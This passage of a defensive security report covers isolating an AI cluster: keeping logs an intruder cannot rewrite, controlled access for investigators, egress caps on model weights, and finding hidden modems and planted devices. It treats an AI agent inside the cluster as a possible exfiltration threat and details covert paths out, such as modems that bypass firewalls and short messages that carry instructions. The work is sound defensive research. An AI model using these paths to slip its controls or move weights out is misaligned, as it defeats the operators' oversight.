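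Simple record formats leave less room to hide data. The operator could restrict each outgoing record to a time, a machine name, an event code from a fixed list and a number, and leave free text on site. The Directorate also recommends acting when the size, volume or type of traffic passes a set threshold. Any hidden data would reach only the owner's log server, so a thief would need access to that server or to someone who can read it. The owner should guard the log server as carefully as the cluster.

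Computers can also leak small amounts of data across an air gap through sound, heat, light or radio emissions, which a diode does not prevent.

### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

An intruder with administrator rights on a server can delete or rewrite its logs. NIST recommends constantly transferring logs to a relatively small number of log servers. Records sent before the intruder took control should be reliable and may show how the intruder got in. Later records are less trustworthy, because the intruder could have written false entries or turned off logging.

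A diode in front of the log server adds protection. The intruder can't log in to the server to delete existing records, but can still send false or malformed ones and might exploit a flaw in the software that reads them. The NCSC suggests diodes for bringing logs and copies of network traffic into an isolated monitoring network. If that network is in the same building and has no outside connection, the diode doesn't affect the cluster's isolation.

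Investigators should compare a server's logs with records from equipment the server doesn't control. If the logs show little activity overnight but a switch recorded a terabyte leaving the server, the logs are probably false. The Directorate tells operators to log both the data that passes through a gateway between networks and attempts to send data out. In an isolated cluster, every such attempt is worth examining, though many will come from ordinary software checking for updates. If the border routers may be compromised, an internal switch should do this logging.

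A paper logbook can help protect digital records. The log server can compute a hash for each hour's logs, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Staff can write the hash in the book and check the logs against it later. A match proves only that nobody changed the logs after they arrived.

Cluster administrators should not be able to delete the stored logs, since an intruder may be using one of their accounts. The Directorate applies similar rules to gateways. It asks that duties be separated so that no single administrator has enough power to abuse the gateway, and that the management path be isolated from all the networks the gateway connects.

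The example cluster could keep its log server in the locked room, behind a diode and with its own screen. The server should not connect to the workstation there, which is on the out-of-band network. If the owner wanted outside staff to see the logs, a second diode could send the logs out over a new carrier circuit. That circuit would be an eighth link to the outside and would have to go on the list of retained links. With the gateway closed, outside staff could keep monitoring the cluster but couldn't send it commands.

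### Live access for investigators

Sometimes a copy of the logs isn't enough. An investigator may need to run a command on a live machine to see which programs are using its network card, then choose the next command based on the output.

| Method | What the investigator can do | Main weakness | Strongest isolation possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Watch alarms and search copied logs | Can't ask the cluster anything | Partial, with inbound traffic fully blocked |
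| Filtered two-way link | Send approved requests and receive approved answers | Costly, and limited to formats chosen in advance | Partial |
| Recorded remote session | Type commands into live machines | An intruder on the investigator's computer gains the same access | Partial |
| Investigator on site | Use any console in the building | Travel time, and the chance to carry data out | Full |

A filtered two-way link involves much more than a firewall. In the Directorate's design, data travels in and out over two physically separate paths, each with its own one-way hardware and filters. The system passes only data that fits a known format. The NCSC also expects hardware to check the structure of untrusted incoming data before any software on the protected side reads it. Such a link could carry a short list of requests to an AI cluster, such as a request for the last hour of logs from a named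 server.

Defense and intelligence agencies have long used these systems, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The Directorate warns that they are expensive to build and likely to cost far more to run than other systems of similar size. The owner of a single staffed cluster would probably do better to have someone in the building answer the requests.

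A remote session is more flexible, but its safety depends on the investigator's computer. The Directorate uses the term "browse-up" for reaching a trusted system from a less trusted device, and advises never doing this with classified systems. A consultant's everyday laptop is therefore a poor choice. The operator could provide a dedicated workstation and block file transfers. Only keystrokes would then go in and only screen contents would come out, though someone could still record the screen.

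### Who may connect, and who keeps the record

NIST advises companies to specify in a contract what outside responders may do and what decisions they can make. It also warns that a service provider may have a malicious employee or an intruder in its systems. The operator should agree on the list of approved investigators in advance, because it is hard to check a stranger's identity by telephone during an incident.

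Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how employees get access to model weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic designed this process for everyday work, but it would suit investigators' sessions on an isolated cluster, provided that the approval system still works after the cluster is disconnected.

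The NCSC advises starting connections from inside the protected network, so that outsiders have no open entry point to attack. This advice needs some adaptation if an intruder or AI agent may already be inside, because a standing permission to connect outward is then also dangerous. It is safer to connect the gateway only for each agreed session, as with administrators' access.

The NCSC also wants the most serious alarm to go off whenever someone tries to use an emergency account. During isolation, emergency accounts may be the only ones that work, so every legitimate login would set it off. Staff should leave the alarm on. They can check each alert against a list of approved sessions and end any session that isn't on it.

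NIST recommends recording what investigators do and protecting the integrity of those records. It accepts paper logbooks, audio or video, and automatic session logging. For a remote session, the gateway can record every command and response, but it should send the recording to the log server during the session. Otherwise, someone who took over the gateway could delete the recording. Access to the recordings should also be limited, because they may describe unfixed security flaws.

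On-site work needs a record too. NIST recommends monitoring service providers whether they work remotely or in the building. A second person could keep the logbook and check any drive that leaves the room. NIST notes that formal chain-of-custody procedures, which track who has held each piece of evidence, aren't necessary in every incident. They are probably worth using if someone may have stolen model weights, since the case could go to court.

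### How long a theft would take

The slower a link is, the longer it takes to steal a large file over it. Sending S bytes over a link of B bits per second takes

t = 8S / B

seconds, because a byte contains eight bits. The table applies this to one terabyte of model weights, an assumed 10 gigabytes of logs a day and a 10-kilobyte message. It ignores overhead, which makes real transfers slower.

| Link speed | Weights (1 TB) | One day's logs (10 GB) | Short message (10 KB) |
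|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 10 megabits per second | About 9 days | 2.2 hours | 8 milliseconds |
| 9,600 bits per second (a serial line) | About 26 years | 96 days | 8 seconds |

A rate limit can therefore protect the weights but not a password. A 10-kilobyte message can hold many stolen credentials or a page of instructions for a program inside the cluster, and it gets through in under 10 seconds even on the serial line. To keep instructions out, the operator has to block inbound traffic or control who can send it.

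The same formula helps choose the speed of a monitoring link. Ten gigabytes of logs a day need an average of about 0.93 megabits per second, so a one-megabit link would be just enough. Copying the weights in the 93 days mentioned earlier would take the entire link, so the logs would stop arriving and someone should notice. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity to avoid attention would need about two and a half years. If the operator sent only alarms and summaries, totaling 100 megabytes a day, the serial line could carry them.

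B has to include the bandwidth of every link that remains open. Slowing the log link to one megabit per second achieves little if the administrators' gateway still runs at one gigabit per second. The intruder also has to be unable to change the limit, so slow hardware is better than a router setting. S is the size of the weights after compression, since a thief would try to shrink them first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this risk.

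A cap on total outgoing data can prevent a complete theft, which a rate limit would only delay. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that. An operator could set such a cap for the whole period of isolation and require two people to raise it.

### How AI developers limit egress

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" along with its model Claude Opus 4. The controls limit the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, stealing them should cause unusual traffic, which security systems can block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected.

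Anthropic didn't give numbers for the limits, so outsiders can't put them into the formula. The bandwidth controls were part of a security standard that didn't cover attacks by states or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reported that setting the limits also helped by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems. It said that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that the controls were a step in that direction.

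*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, which lets a server running a model send out a message only if it matches an incoming request. A program on the server then couldn't start a transfer by itself, although an outside accomplice could still send requests. The paper suggests also checking users' identities and monitoring the traffic.

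The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would have developers set a physical limit on outgoing data based on the model's size and the threats they expect. The limit is meant to hold even if every attempt to detect theft fails. To leave enough capacity for useful work, developers could keep systems that move a lot of data inside the protected zone and send out only what users need, such as a model's final answer without its written reasoning.

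Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that text generally compresses better than model weights, so a developer can compress the model's answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. It also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a very low-bandwidth link. That model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply to the user.

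Because an isolated cluster serves no customers, its owner can set the limit on outbound data by the volume of alarms and logs alone. Under any of these schemes, a company that serves customers must also leave room for the responses it sends them.

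## Hidden connections: modems, satellite terminals and unrecorded links

A limit on outgoing data protects only the links it applies to. An operator can't limit, log or plan to disconnect a connection they don't know exists. The modem in the example cluster's cooling plant is one such connection. Others come from carriers, neighbors, staff and intruders, and each kind requires a different search.

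### How hidden connections arise

A cross-connect is a cable that a data center's owner runs between two cabinets, often from a carrier's equipment to a customer's. The table lists forgotten cross-connects along with the other main types of hidden connection.

| Origin | Path it opens | Does cutting the recorded uplinks close it? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's modem in cooling, power or building equipment | From a mobile network to the equipment's controller, and on to any network the controller joins | No |
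| A forgotten circuit or cross-connect | From a carrier or another cabinet to a switch inside the cluster | No, unless it happens to end at a port that the technician clears |
| A neighboring customer or sister site | Through shared equipment or an unrecorded link, then out over the neighbor's uplinks | No |
| A device that staff install for convenience | From a mobile or satellite network to whatever computer it connects to | No if it has its own radio, yes if it is only software that uses the main uplink |
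| A device that an intruder plants | From a mobile network to a switch port or a server | No if it has its own radio, yes if it relies on the main uplink |

A cellular backup link that the operator installed deliberately belongs on the list of retained links, and it is a hidden connection only if it is missing from that list.

### Modems that come with the equipment

Suppliers fit modems to industrial equipment to watch for faults without visiting the site. Control Global, a magazine for industrial engineers, points out that owners tend to trust such a modem completely, as part of the machine, although modems carry data both ways. A modem that the supplier says is for monitoring may therefore also let commands in.

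Port cranes are the best-documented case. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Chinese Cranes Special Edition* (2025) reports on 11 missions to examine Chinese-made cranes at American ports. The teams found cellular modems on some of the cranes. One modem was on a spreader, the part that grips the container, and was missing from the electrical schematics. The modems connected to a computer with full control of the spreader, bypassing all the port's network security and monitoring. They played no part in normal operation, and the cranes no longer have them.

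A congressional inquiry had made the first finding public in March 2024. It also found a modem in another port's server room, next to the cranes' firewall, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to DHS on CCP-Backed Company Operating at U.S. Ports* (2024). The modems on the cranes weren't in the purchase contracts, and port officials couldn't determine why they had been installed. The Coast Guard gave no installation date, so it isn't clear how long they had gone unnoticed.

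The state-owned manufacturer ZPMC, which made about 80% of the cranes of this type in the United States, replied that its cranes pose no cybersecurity threat, according to WorldCargo News' *ZPMC denies cybersecurity threats to U.S. ports* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the American Association of Port Authorities knew of no security breach from the cranes and complained of "alarmist media reports". The Coast Guard teams didn't see any malicious activity either, but on most missions they were looking for weaknesses rather than intruders, and they warned that poor logging would make it hard to tell an intruder from a technician. The cranes are good evidence that a modem with real control can be missing from the drawings, but not that anyone used one for an attack.

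The same teams found modems in the cranes' elevators, installed to call for help if someone got stuck. The modems didn't appear to have any data connection to the rest of the crane. Elevators in a data center may have similar modems, which would be harmless to the cluster if their wiring is separate, but someone has to inspect the wiring to confirm that.

The evidence on solar equipment is much weaker. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, and found communication devices that the product documents didn't mention. In the same story, which TechCentral republished, Reuters reported that similar devices, including cellular radios, had been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Its sources were two unnamed people, who wouldn't name the manufacturers or say how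 many devices had been found. The US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries.

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements". The US energy department said that undocumented functions may have no malicious intent, but that buyers need to know about them. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo", which seems fair. Still, data centers keep large banks of batteries for power cuts, so opening up one unit of each model is a cheap precaution.

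Owners may know that a supplier has a link to their machine but not how much of the machine it can reach. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't reach them. Ruter reported in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, for software updates and diagnostics. The access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. The cameras weren't connected to the internet. The other bus, from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, couldn't receive updates over the air.

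Fortune (2025) reported that Yutong told a newspaper it encrypts the data and uses it only for maintenance and improvements, and that the company said in a statement that it stores the data in Germany. *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, published by Sustainable Bus, reports the company's stronger claim that remote control is technically impossible. Yutong said that updates need the operator's approval and don't affect the systems that control the vehicle. This conflicts with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply. Ruter's account deserves more weight on what the link could reach, because its experts examined the bus. Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had misused the access, according to ScandAsia.

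Ruter also found that the bus had only one route between its critical functions and the outside, which made it easy to isolate. It decided to build a firewall under its own control and to delay incoming signals, so that its staff can inspect an update before the bus receives it. If a pump supplier needs a link to a cluster, the cluster's owner could similarly route the supplier's traffic through equipment that the owner controls and can unplug.

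Attackers target industrial controllers they can reach. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) describes a CISA alert from July 30, 2026 about attacks on water systems. The attackers changed passwords to lock out the operators and altered the controllers' addresses to disconnect them, which led to boil-water notices. CISA warned that operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed cellular modems without documenting them. A hidden modem with a public address would expose a cooling controller to the same attacks, though the water system attackers may not have used undocumented modems.

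An owner shouldn't count on outsiders to warn them about an exposed device. Censys explains that a researcher who finds an exposed controller on a mobile carrier's network may be able to identify only the carrier, which doesn't control the device and may not pass the warning on.

A device listed in the inventory can still contain an unlisted connection. *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* (Baines, 2026) describes a router, bought on Amazon from a small New York company, whose built-in software contacted a forgotten internet domain. When Baines, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, took over the domain, hundreds of routers contacted it, almost all of them in China. Cutting the recorded uplinks would stop such a router from reaching outside networks unless it had another connection, such as its own cellular link.

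### Forgotten cables and other people's uplinks

Well-documented cases of forgotten circuits are hard to find, perhaps because an operator who discovers one simply unplugs it. A circuit could easily be forgotten if a builder orders one for the construction office's internet and nobody cancels it when the project ends. If the cable ends at a switch in the building network instead of at a border router, pulling the optics from the border routers won't disconnect it.

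The circuit might appear on the owner's bills, but not if the builder is still paying for it. The carriers and the building's landlord may have better records, so the operator should ask each for a list of every circuit and cross-connect that enters the cluster's rooms.

A cluster can also reach the internet through a neighbor's connection. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to look for shared routing and switching equipment, "particularly in data centres", and for shared storage networks. A storage system that serves both the cluster and another company poses the same problem as a file server shared with the owner's offices. The difference is that the remaining uplinks belong to the other company, and the landlord may control the settings.

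In such a case, neither customer can see the whole path. The cluster's operator sees one cable to a storage system, and the neighbor sees another. Only someone with access to both networks can trace the full route, and a contract should specify who that is. A similar problem arises when engineers at a sister site add an internet connection without telling anyone at the cluster.

### Devices that staff install

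In the spring of 2023, 17 chiefs (senior enlisted sailors) on the warship USS Manchester secretly bought a Starlink satellite dish and installed it on top of the ship before a deployment to the western Pacific. The Air Force Times (2024), citing a Navy investigation, reported that they used it to check sports scores, text home and stream movies while the rest of the crew had no access to it. The Navy restricts internet access at sea partly for security.

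The Starlink dish on the US Navy warship was discovered four months into the deployment, according to KPBS (2024). The ship had a crew of roughly 100, but the dish was relatively out of view on an outside deck. Defence Connect's *US Navy investigation uncovers illegal Starlink Wi-Fi plot aboard combat vessel* explains that the chiefs first called their Wi-Fi network "Stinky", then renamed it to look like a wireless printer. The ship's most senior enlisted leader, Grisel Marrero, lied to the commanding officer about it, Fortune (2024) reported, and the Navy removed Marrero from the post.

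The published accounts describe a breach of the rules and don't suggest that an adversary used the network. A dish that serves only people's phones becomes a path into an AI cluster when somebody joins its Wi-Fi with a laptop that is also plugged into a management switch. The ship's case is also a reason to bring in surveyors from elsewhere, because the people hiding the dish included the person the crew would normally have reported it to.

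Convenience at work can be as strong a motive as entertainment. Computers on a port crane sit at about the height of a 20-story building, and the elevator is slow and sometimes unavailable. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command found that technicians often add their own remote access to avoid climbing the stairs. A data center technician who is tired of driving in at night to reset a pump has much the same reason to add it.

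Banning these devices will probably work better if staff have an approved alternative. For a crane that is normally disconnected from all networks, the Coast Guard recommends choosing one port and one cable for any temporary connection. Staff follow written rules on who may use it and when, notify the security team each time, and afterward unplug the cable and check the isolation. The same procedure would suit a cooling plant without much change.

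### Devices that intruders plant

In the clearest case of hostile use, described by the security company Group-IB in 2025, intruders plugged a Raspberry Pi (a cheap, credit-card-sized computer) into the same network switch as a bank's cash machine. Its 4G modem let them reach the bank's internal network over a mobile network without passing through the firewall.

Before the investigators found the Raspberry Pi, they noticed that a server used to monitor the bank's network was sending out a signal every 600 seconds and repeatedly trying to contact the device. Their standard tools couldn't show which program was responsible, because the intruders had hidden it. The team recorded the server's connections once a second for ten minutes, then copied its memory and found two malicious programs with the name of an ordinary Linux component.

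Removing the Raspberry Pi didn't end the intrusion, because the intruders could still get in through the bank's mail server, which had its own internet connection. Cutting only the bank's recorded uplinks would have closed the mail server's route but left the Raspberry Pi working, so the bank needed to do both.

The monitoring server could reach almost every other server in the data center, which made it as useful to the intruders as a cluster's management network would be. They wanted to approve fraudulent cash withdrawals, but Group-IB says they didn't get that far. It doesn't say how long the device had been in place. In a longer report on the same intruders, Group-IB (2025) found that in several cases they had kept access to banks' systems for years, and that the earliest break-in was in 2017. This refers to their access in general, not to planted hardware.

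Schneier (2018) described earlier attacks of this kind in *Banks Attacked through Malicious Hardware Connected to the Local Network*. A reader commenting on the piece recalled a 2013 attack on the British bank Barclays that used a KVM switch, a device for operating a computer's keyboard and screen from elsewhere. The reader also warned that a small computer could fit inside a network socket's faceplate or partway along a cable under the floor.

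Someone has to be in the building to plant a device, so a remote intruder or an AI agent would need help from a guard, cleaner, contractor or employee. Locked cabinets and escorts for visitors make this harder, but an owner worried about state-backed thieves should still assume that they might succeed.

### Evidence from data centers

None of these cases happened in an AI cluster, and there seems to be no public count of hidden modems in data centers. The available studies instead measure how closely the power and cooling equipment is connected to the internet.

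Claroty's *State of CPS Security* covers more than 750,000 devices at some of the world's largest data centers. Of 174,577 power, cooling and other infrastructure devices, only 993 were directly exposed to the internet. But 32,157, or 18%, were "one hop away", meaning they communicated with another system that made risky connections to the internet. The share was 41% for the units that distribute power to racks and 33% for heating and cooling systems. Claroty sells security for such equipment, and its figures include only connections that its tools could detect, which would leave out a modem with no traffic on the building's network.

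Many of those one-hop paths probably run through the sites' main uplinks, in which case cutting the uplinks would close them. The figures are more useful as a sign that cooling and power equipment often connects to ordinary computers. Such a connection forms the second half of the route from the example cluster's modem to its servers.

The security company TrendAI searched the public internet for building and industrial controllers within one kilometer of more than 1,000 American data centers and identified 6,300. Data centers with permits from 2021 or later were more than twice as likely to have such devices nearby as those with permits from before 2010. A controller one kilometer away may well belong to a hotel or a hospital, so the study doesn't show how many belong to the data centers.

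Suppliers' access to data center equipment is common. A 2023 survey by the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory organization, found that nearly half of operators had turned on remote monitoring for equipment such as generators and cooling controls, according to the software company Neeve. About 12% allowed remote control. The people answering the survey knew about these connections, but their network teams may not have. Cisco (2026), which sells products for securing power and cooling systems, lists limited visibility, suppliers' access and divided ownership among the reasons these systems are hard to secure. Ownership is divided at the example cluster, where one team bought the cooling plant and another drew the network diagrams.

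On this evidence, hidden connections in data centers are plausible and probably not rare, but nobody can put a reliable number on them.

### How to find them

No single method finds every type, and the gaps differ.

| Method | What it finds best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, carrier and SIM records | Circuits and modems that the owner pays for | Anything that a supplier, employee or intruder pays for |
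| Port-by-port tracing | Forgotten cables and planted devices | Radios inside sealed equipment |
| Network access control | Unknown devices on a managed switch | A modem attached to an approved device |
| Traffic monitoring | Devices that contact the cluster's machines | Devices that are idle, or on a network that nobody monitors |
| Radio survey | Active modems and Wi-Fi networks | A modem that is silent during the survey |
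| Shielded test or dismantling | Radios inside one piece of equipment | Differences between that unit and the others |

The easiest way to start looking for hidden connections is to check the records. For each connection, the Australian Signals Directorate wants the operator to record who owns the systems at both ends, which outside company is involved, what data flows and whom to call in an emergency. Staff should update the entry whenever they change the connection. But a supplier may hold the SIM contract itself. If Yutong paid for the Romanian SIM card, for example, the card would not have appeared on a Norwegian phone bill.

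The operator therefore has to ask suppliers directly, preferably before buying. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command noticed that the ports with the best crane security had aggressively challenged demands for remote access in their contracts. It recommends regular physical inspections to check that the equipment matches what the contract allows. GSA's *Building Technologies Technical Reference Guide* (2024), which sets rules for control systems in US government buildings, includes a section on cellular connections and a process for approving devices.

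In port-by-port tracing, a technician follows each cable from its port to the far end and compares the result with the diagram. At two minutes per cable, tracing the 9,216 cables in the compute fabric of NVIDIA's reference design would take one person about 307 hours. The border routers, management switches, storage network and building network are sensible places to start, because an outside connection is more likely there. Software can list what is attached to most of the compute fabric.

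Tracing the network cables may not reveal every outside connection in the cooling plant. The example cluster's modem has no outside cable, so the technician has to open the control cabinets and look for antennas, SIM slots and small devices whose purpose nobody knows.

Network access control makes a switch refuse any device that it can't identify as approved. It might have blocked the Raspberry Pi at the bank, unless the device copied an approved machine's identity. It wouldn't have detected the modem on the crane, which was attached to a legitimate computer. Some systems check each device with a central server, which must be inside the cluster for new equipment to work during isolation.

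Traffic monitoring must run long enough to catch links that are rarely active. The signal at the bank came once every ten minutes, so a five-minute recording would have had only an even chance of catching it. A modem that waits for a call from outside may produce no traffic on the internal network for months.

For a radio survey, someone walks through the building with a receiver and looks for transmissions that don't come from known equipment. Staff should leave their phones outside, because a phone's signal looks much like a modem's. The survey also needs to cover more than the mobile phone bands. TechRadar's *Strengthening the UK's data center infrastructure* notes that many building devices use Wi-Fi or LoRa, a low-power, long-range radio system, and the Uptime Institute (2026) says that cameras, scanners and sensors in data centers typically use wireless links.

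The surveyor should match each transmitter to a physical device rather than rely on network names. On the Manchester, this would have shown that what appeared in the list of names as another printer didn't exist. A satellite dish sends its signal upward in a narrow beam, so inspecting the roof may be more useful than using a receiver in the corridor.

Modems that transmit briefly are the hardest to detect. If a modem sends a one-minute report each day at an unknown time, a surveyor listening nearby for two hours has about an 8% chance of detecting it. A receiver left in place for a full day would detect it if the modem kept to its schedule, but not if it transmitted only when a pump failed.

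Testing equipment in a shielded room removes the background noise, so any signal detected must come from the equipment itself. Ruter's experts dismantled the buses in a room that blocked all outside signals, according to MojaNorwegia's *China Could Shut Down Buses in Oslo. Test Reveals Major Security Risks*. But a cellular modem normally listens for a base station before it transmits, so it may not transmit in a shielded room. Testers need to supply a small base station or open the equipment.

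A buyer could test one pump controller in a shielded room before ordering fifty, but an installed cooling plant can't be tested this way. Shielding the cluster's own rooms might block a modem inside them, but it wouldn't stop a modem in a rooftop cooling unit, which could still reach the servers by cable. The shielding would also interfere with the radios that technicians use during an isolation.

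When a search turns up a modem, staff should find out what it does before removing it, unless an incident is under way. The modem may carry the only alarm for a failing pump. If nobody can explain the device, staff should disconnect its links, keep it for investigators, and then look for other ways in, as the bank had to.

### The chance of missing one

Even a small chance of a hidden link in each device adds up over a large site. If each of n devices independently has a probability p of containing one, the probability that the site has at least one is

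P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a site has 200 pumps, power units, cameras and similar devices, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of having a hidden link, the probability P that at least one has such a link is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a survey finds 90% of hidden links and staff remove them, each device's chance falls to 0.05%, and P falls to 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 10%.

These inputs are illustrative, not measurements, and the answer depends heavily on them.

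| Chance per device | At least one link before the survey | At least one link after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 10% |
| 2% | 98% | 33% |

Under these assumptions, a survey that finds no links may still have missed one. In the 0.5% case, the chance of this is still about 10%, because finding none in some devices is no evidence about the rest.

Real devices aren't independent, since a supplier that fits a modem to one pump probably fits the same modem to every pump of that model. Suppose the 200 devices come in ten batches of 20 identical units, and each batch has a 0.5% chance of having a modem in every unit. The average number of modems per site is still one, but the chance of having any falls to about 5%, and a site that has any has at least 20. A technician who finds one modem should therefore check every other unit of the same model.

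The survey may also miss several modems for the same reason. If it has an independent 10% chance of missing each modem, repeating it would cut the share missed to about 1%. But if it misses one modem because that model transmits only during a fault, it will miss the others of that model too, and so will a repeat survey. In that case, opening a cabinet is more useful than searching the building with a receiver again.

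## Checking that the cluster is isolated

Once staff have cut the links, somebody has to decide whether to declare the cluster isolated. People may offer that person any of three claims as if they meant the same thing:

- The configuration forbids outside traffic, so the recorded routers and switches would drop any packet that tried to cross the boundary.
- No traffic is passing, at least where and when somebody looked.
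- No path exists, so no chain of working connections joins the cluster to an outside network.

Only the claim that no path exists matches the graph definition of full isolation. A cluster with a forgotten modem could satisfy the other two claims, because the modem bypasses the routers and may be silent for most of the day. A cluster can also be isolated despite careless settings. If a technician has removed every optic and there is no other link, nothing can leave even if the access lists permit everything.

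No single test can prove that the cluster is isolated, because a path to an outside network could run through any device in the building. One successful connection would disprove isolation, but failed attempts only make it more likely. Staff therefore need several methods, chosen so that each can find paths the others miss.

### Checks over the network

The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to check the isolation as soon as it is in place and to keep checking for as long as it lasts. It starts with routing tables, which routers use to decide where to send packets. Staff should read the tables on both sides of the boundary, because an office router may still have a route into the cluster even when the cluster's own tables show no route out. They should look especially for static routes, which administrators enter by hand and which can remain after the connection they were meant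 for is gone.

This check is quicker if all the cluster's addresses, and no others, begin with the same digits, because a cluster route in an office router is then easy to spot. The Directorate also suggests that routers automatically log each route change and each new neighboring router, with an alert when a change may mean that the two networks have joined. Routing tables are evidence of how the network is configured, but they are only as reliable as the routers that display them.

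In a reachability test, a machine on one side of the boundary tries to contact a machine on the other. The Directorate wants monitoring tools to run these tests regularly in both directions and alert staff if the controls have failed or been removed. A failed connection is weak evidence of isolation unless the same test succeeded before the cut, since the test itself may be broken. The tests should also use several kinds of traffic, because a network can block pings, the usual test messages, but still allow name lookups. A packet may get out even if the reply can't get back, so someone has to check whether packets are reaching the outside machine.

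If the operator has kept the administrators' gateway open, tests through it will succeed. To check for partial isolation, staff can unplug the gateway for a few minutes and run the tests again. Any test that still succeeds went through a path that isn't on the list of retained links.

Routers also count the packets and bytes that pass through each port. The count on an empty port shouldn't change. If staff have blocked a port only through its settings, it may still carry routing messages, so they need to know what its count normally looks like. The Directorate recommends monitoring traffic at key points inside the protected network. This could catch traffic that the border routers would never record, such as a server sending gigabytes toward the building network.

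Someone with no access to the site can check whether its routes have disappeared from the internet, without relying on data from the cluster's own routers. When Facebook went offline in October 2021, Cloudflare saw a burst of route changes at about 15:40 UTC and found key routes gone by 15:58, according to *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook*. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, also saw large-scale route withdrawals from outside Facebook's network, according to its *Facebook Outage Analysis*.

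The withdrawal of the cluster's routes is narrow evidence of isolation because it doesn't stop outbound packets. A private link may not appear in the internet's routing at all, and a modem uses the mobile carrier's addresses. If the company announces one large block of addresses for all its sites, cutting off one cluster may not change anything that outsiders can see.

### Checks on the cables

CI Fortify doesn't cover light measurements or seals, so the case for them rests on how the equipment works.

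A technician can measure the light in an optical fiber with a handheld meter. Meters usually show the power in dBm, a scale on which 0 is one milliwatt and each drop of 10 divides the power by ten. Some receivers for long links work at around −24 dBm, or about four thousandths of a milliwatt, so the reading must be well below that before the technician can call the fiber dark. Most links use one fiber for each direction, so the technician has to measure both. Many optics also measure the light they receive, but the router displays that reading, so a handheld meter gives better evidence if an intruder may control the router.

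Light on the fiber means that equipment is sending, even if only an idle signal. The technician should unplug a dark fiber too and seal the end, because a dark fiber only shows that nothing was sending at that moment, and somebody could switch on the equipment an hour later.

Staff inspect cable entries by finding every place where a cable comes through the walls, floor or roof and accounting for each cable, including telephone and alarm lines, which network diagrams often omit. They can then put numbered seals on the unplugged ports, the router cabinets and the ducts, and write the numbers in a paper logbook. A broken or replaced seal shows that somebody has been there since the last check, although seals won't stop anyone from getting in.

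| Method | Claim it mainly supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading routing tables | The configuration forbids outside traffic | Unrecorded devices, and routers that display false tables |
| Automated proof of the settings | The configuration forbids outside traffic | Anything missing from the model |
| Counting traffic | No traffic is passing | Idle links and ports that nobody monitors |
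| Reachability tests | No path exists for the packets tried | Other kinds of traffic, and other starting points |
| Watching routes from outside | No path exists from the internet to the cluster's public addresses | Outbound traffic, private links and modems |
| Measuring light | No path exists over the fibers measured | Copper cables, radios and equipment that somebody turns on later |
| Inspecting and sealing entries | No path exists by cable | Radios, and cables that the inspectors overlooked |

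If staff at the example cluster removed all five optics and closed the gateway but left the modem in the cooling plant connected, every method in the table could miss it. The modem isn't in the routing tables or the model, it has no cable through the wall, and a test sent to the cluster's usual addresses wouldn't go through it. Traffic monitoring on the building network might detect it, but only while somebody was using it. The isolation plan therefore includes having a technician open the cabinets, and the checks should include tracing devices and surveying for radio signals.

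When the shift leader records that the cluster is isolated, the entry should also give the time, the links staff removed, the tests they ran and the rooms nobody has searched yet.

### Proving that the settings block every packet

Staff can't test every possible packet. Router rules commonly match on a packet's source and destination addresses, protocol and port numbers. In IPv4 these fields total 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 640 trillion years.

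*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) describes a way to check packets in groups. It treats a packet's header, the part that carries its addresses and handling instructions, as a string of bits. The pattern 10xx stands for every header that starts with 10, because each x can be 0 or 1. The method models each device as a function, T, which takes a header h arriving at a port p and returns the headers that come out and the ports they leave from. If the device drops the packet, T returns an empty set. Another function, Γ, moves packets along the cables without changing them.

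To find out whether anything can get from a to b, the software starts with every possible header at a and applies the functions in order along a route:

Tₙ(Γ(Tₙ₋₁(… Γ(T₁(h, p)) …)))

It does this for every route from a to b and combines the results. If no headers are left at b, no packet can get from a to b under the settings in the model.

To find which packets in a set match a rule, the software compares the set's header pattern with the rule's pattern bit by bit. If one pattern has an x and the other has a digit, the result is that digit. If both have the same digit, the result is also that digit. If one pattern has a 0 in any position where the other has a 1, no header fits both patterns.

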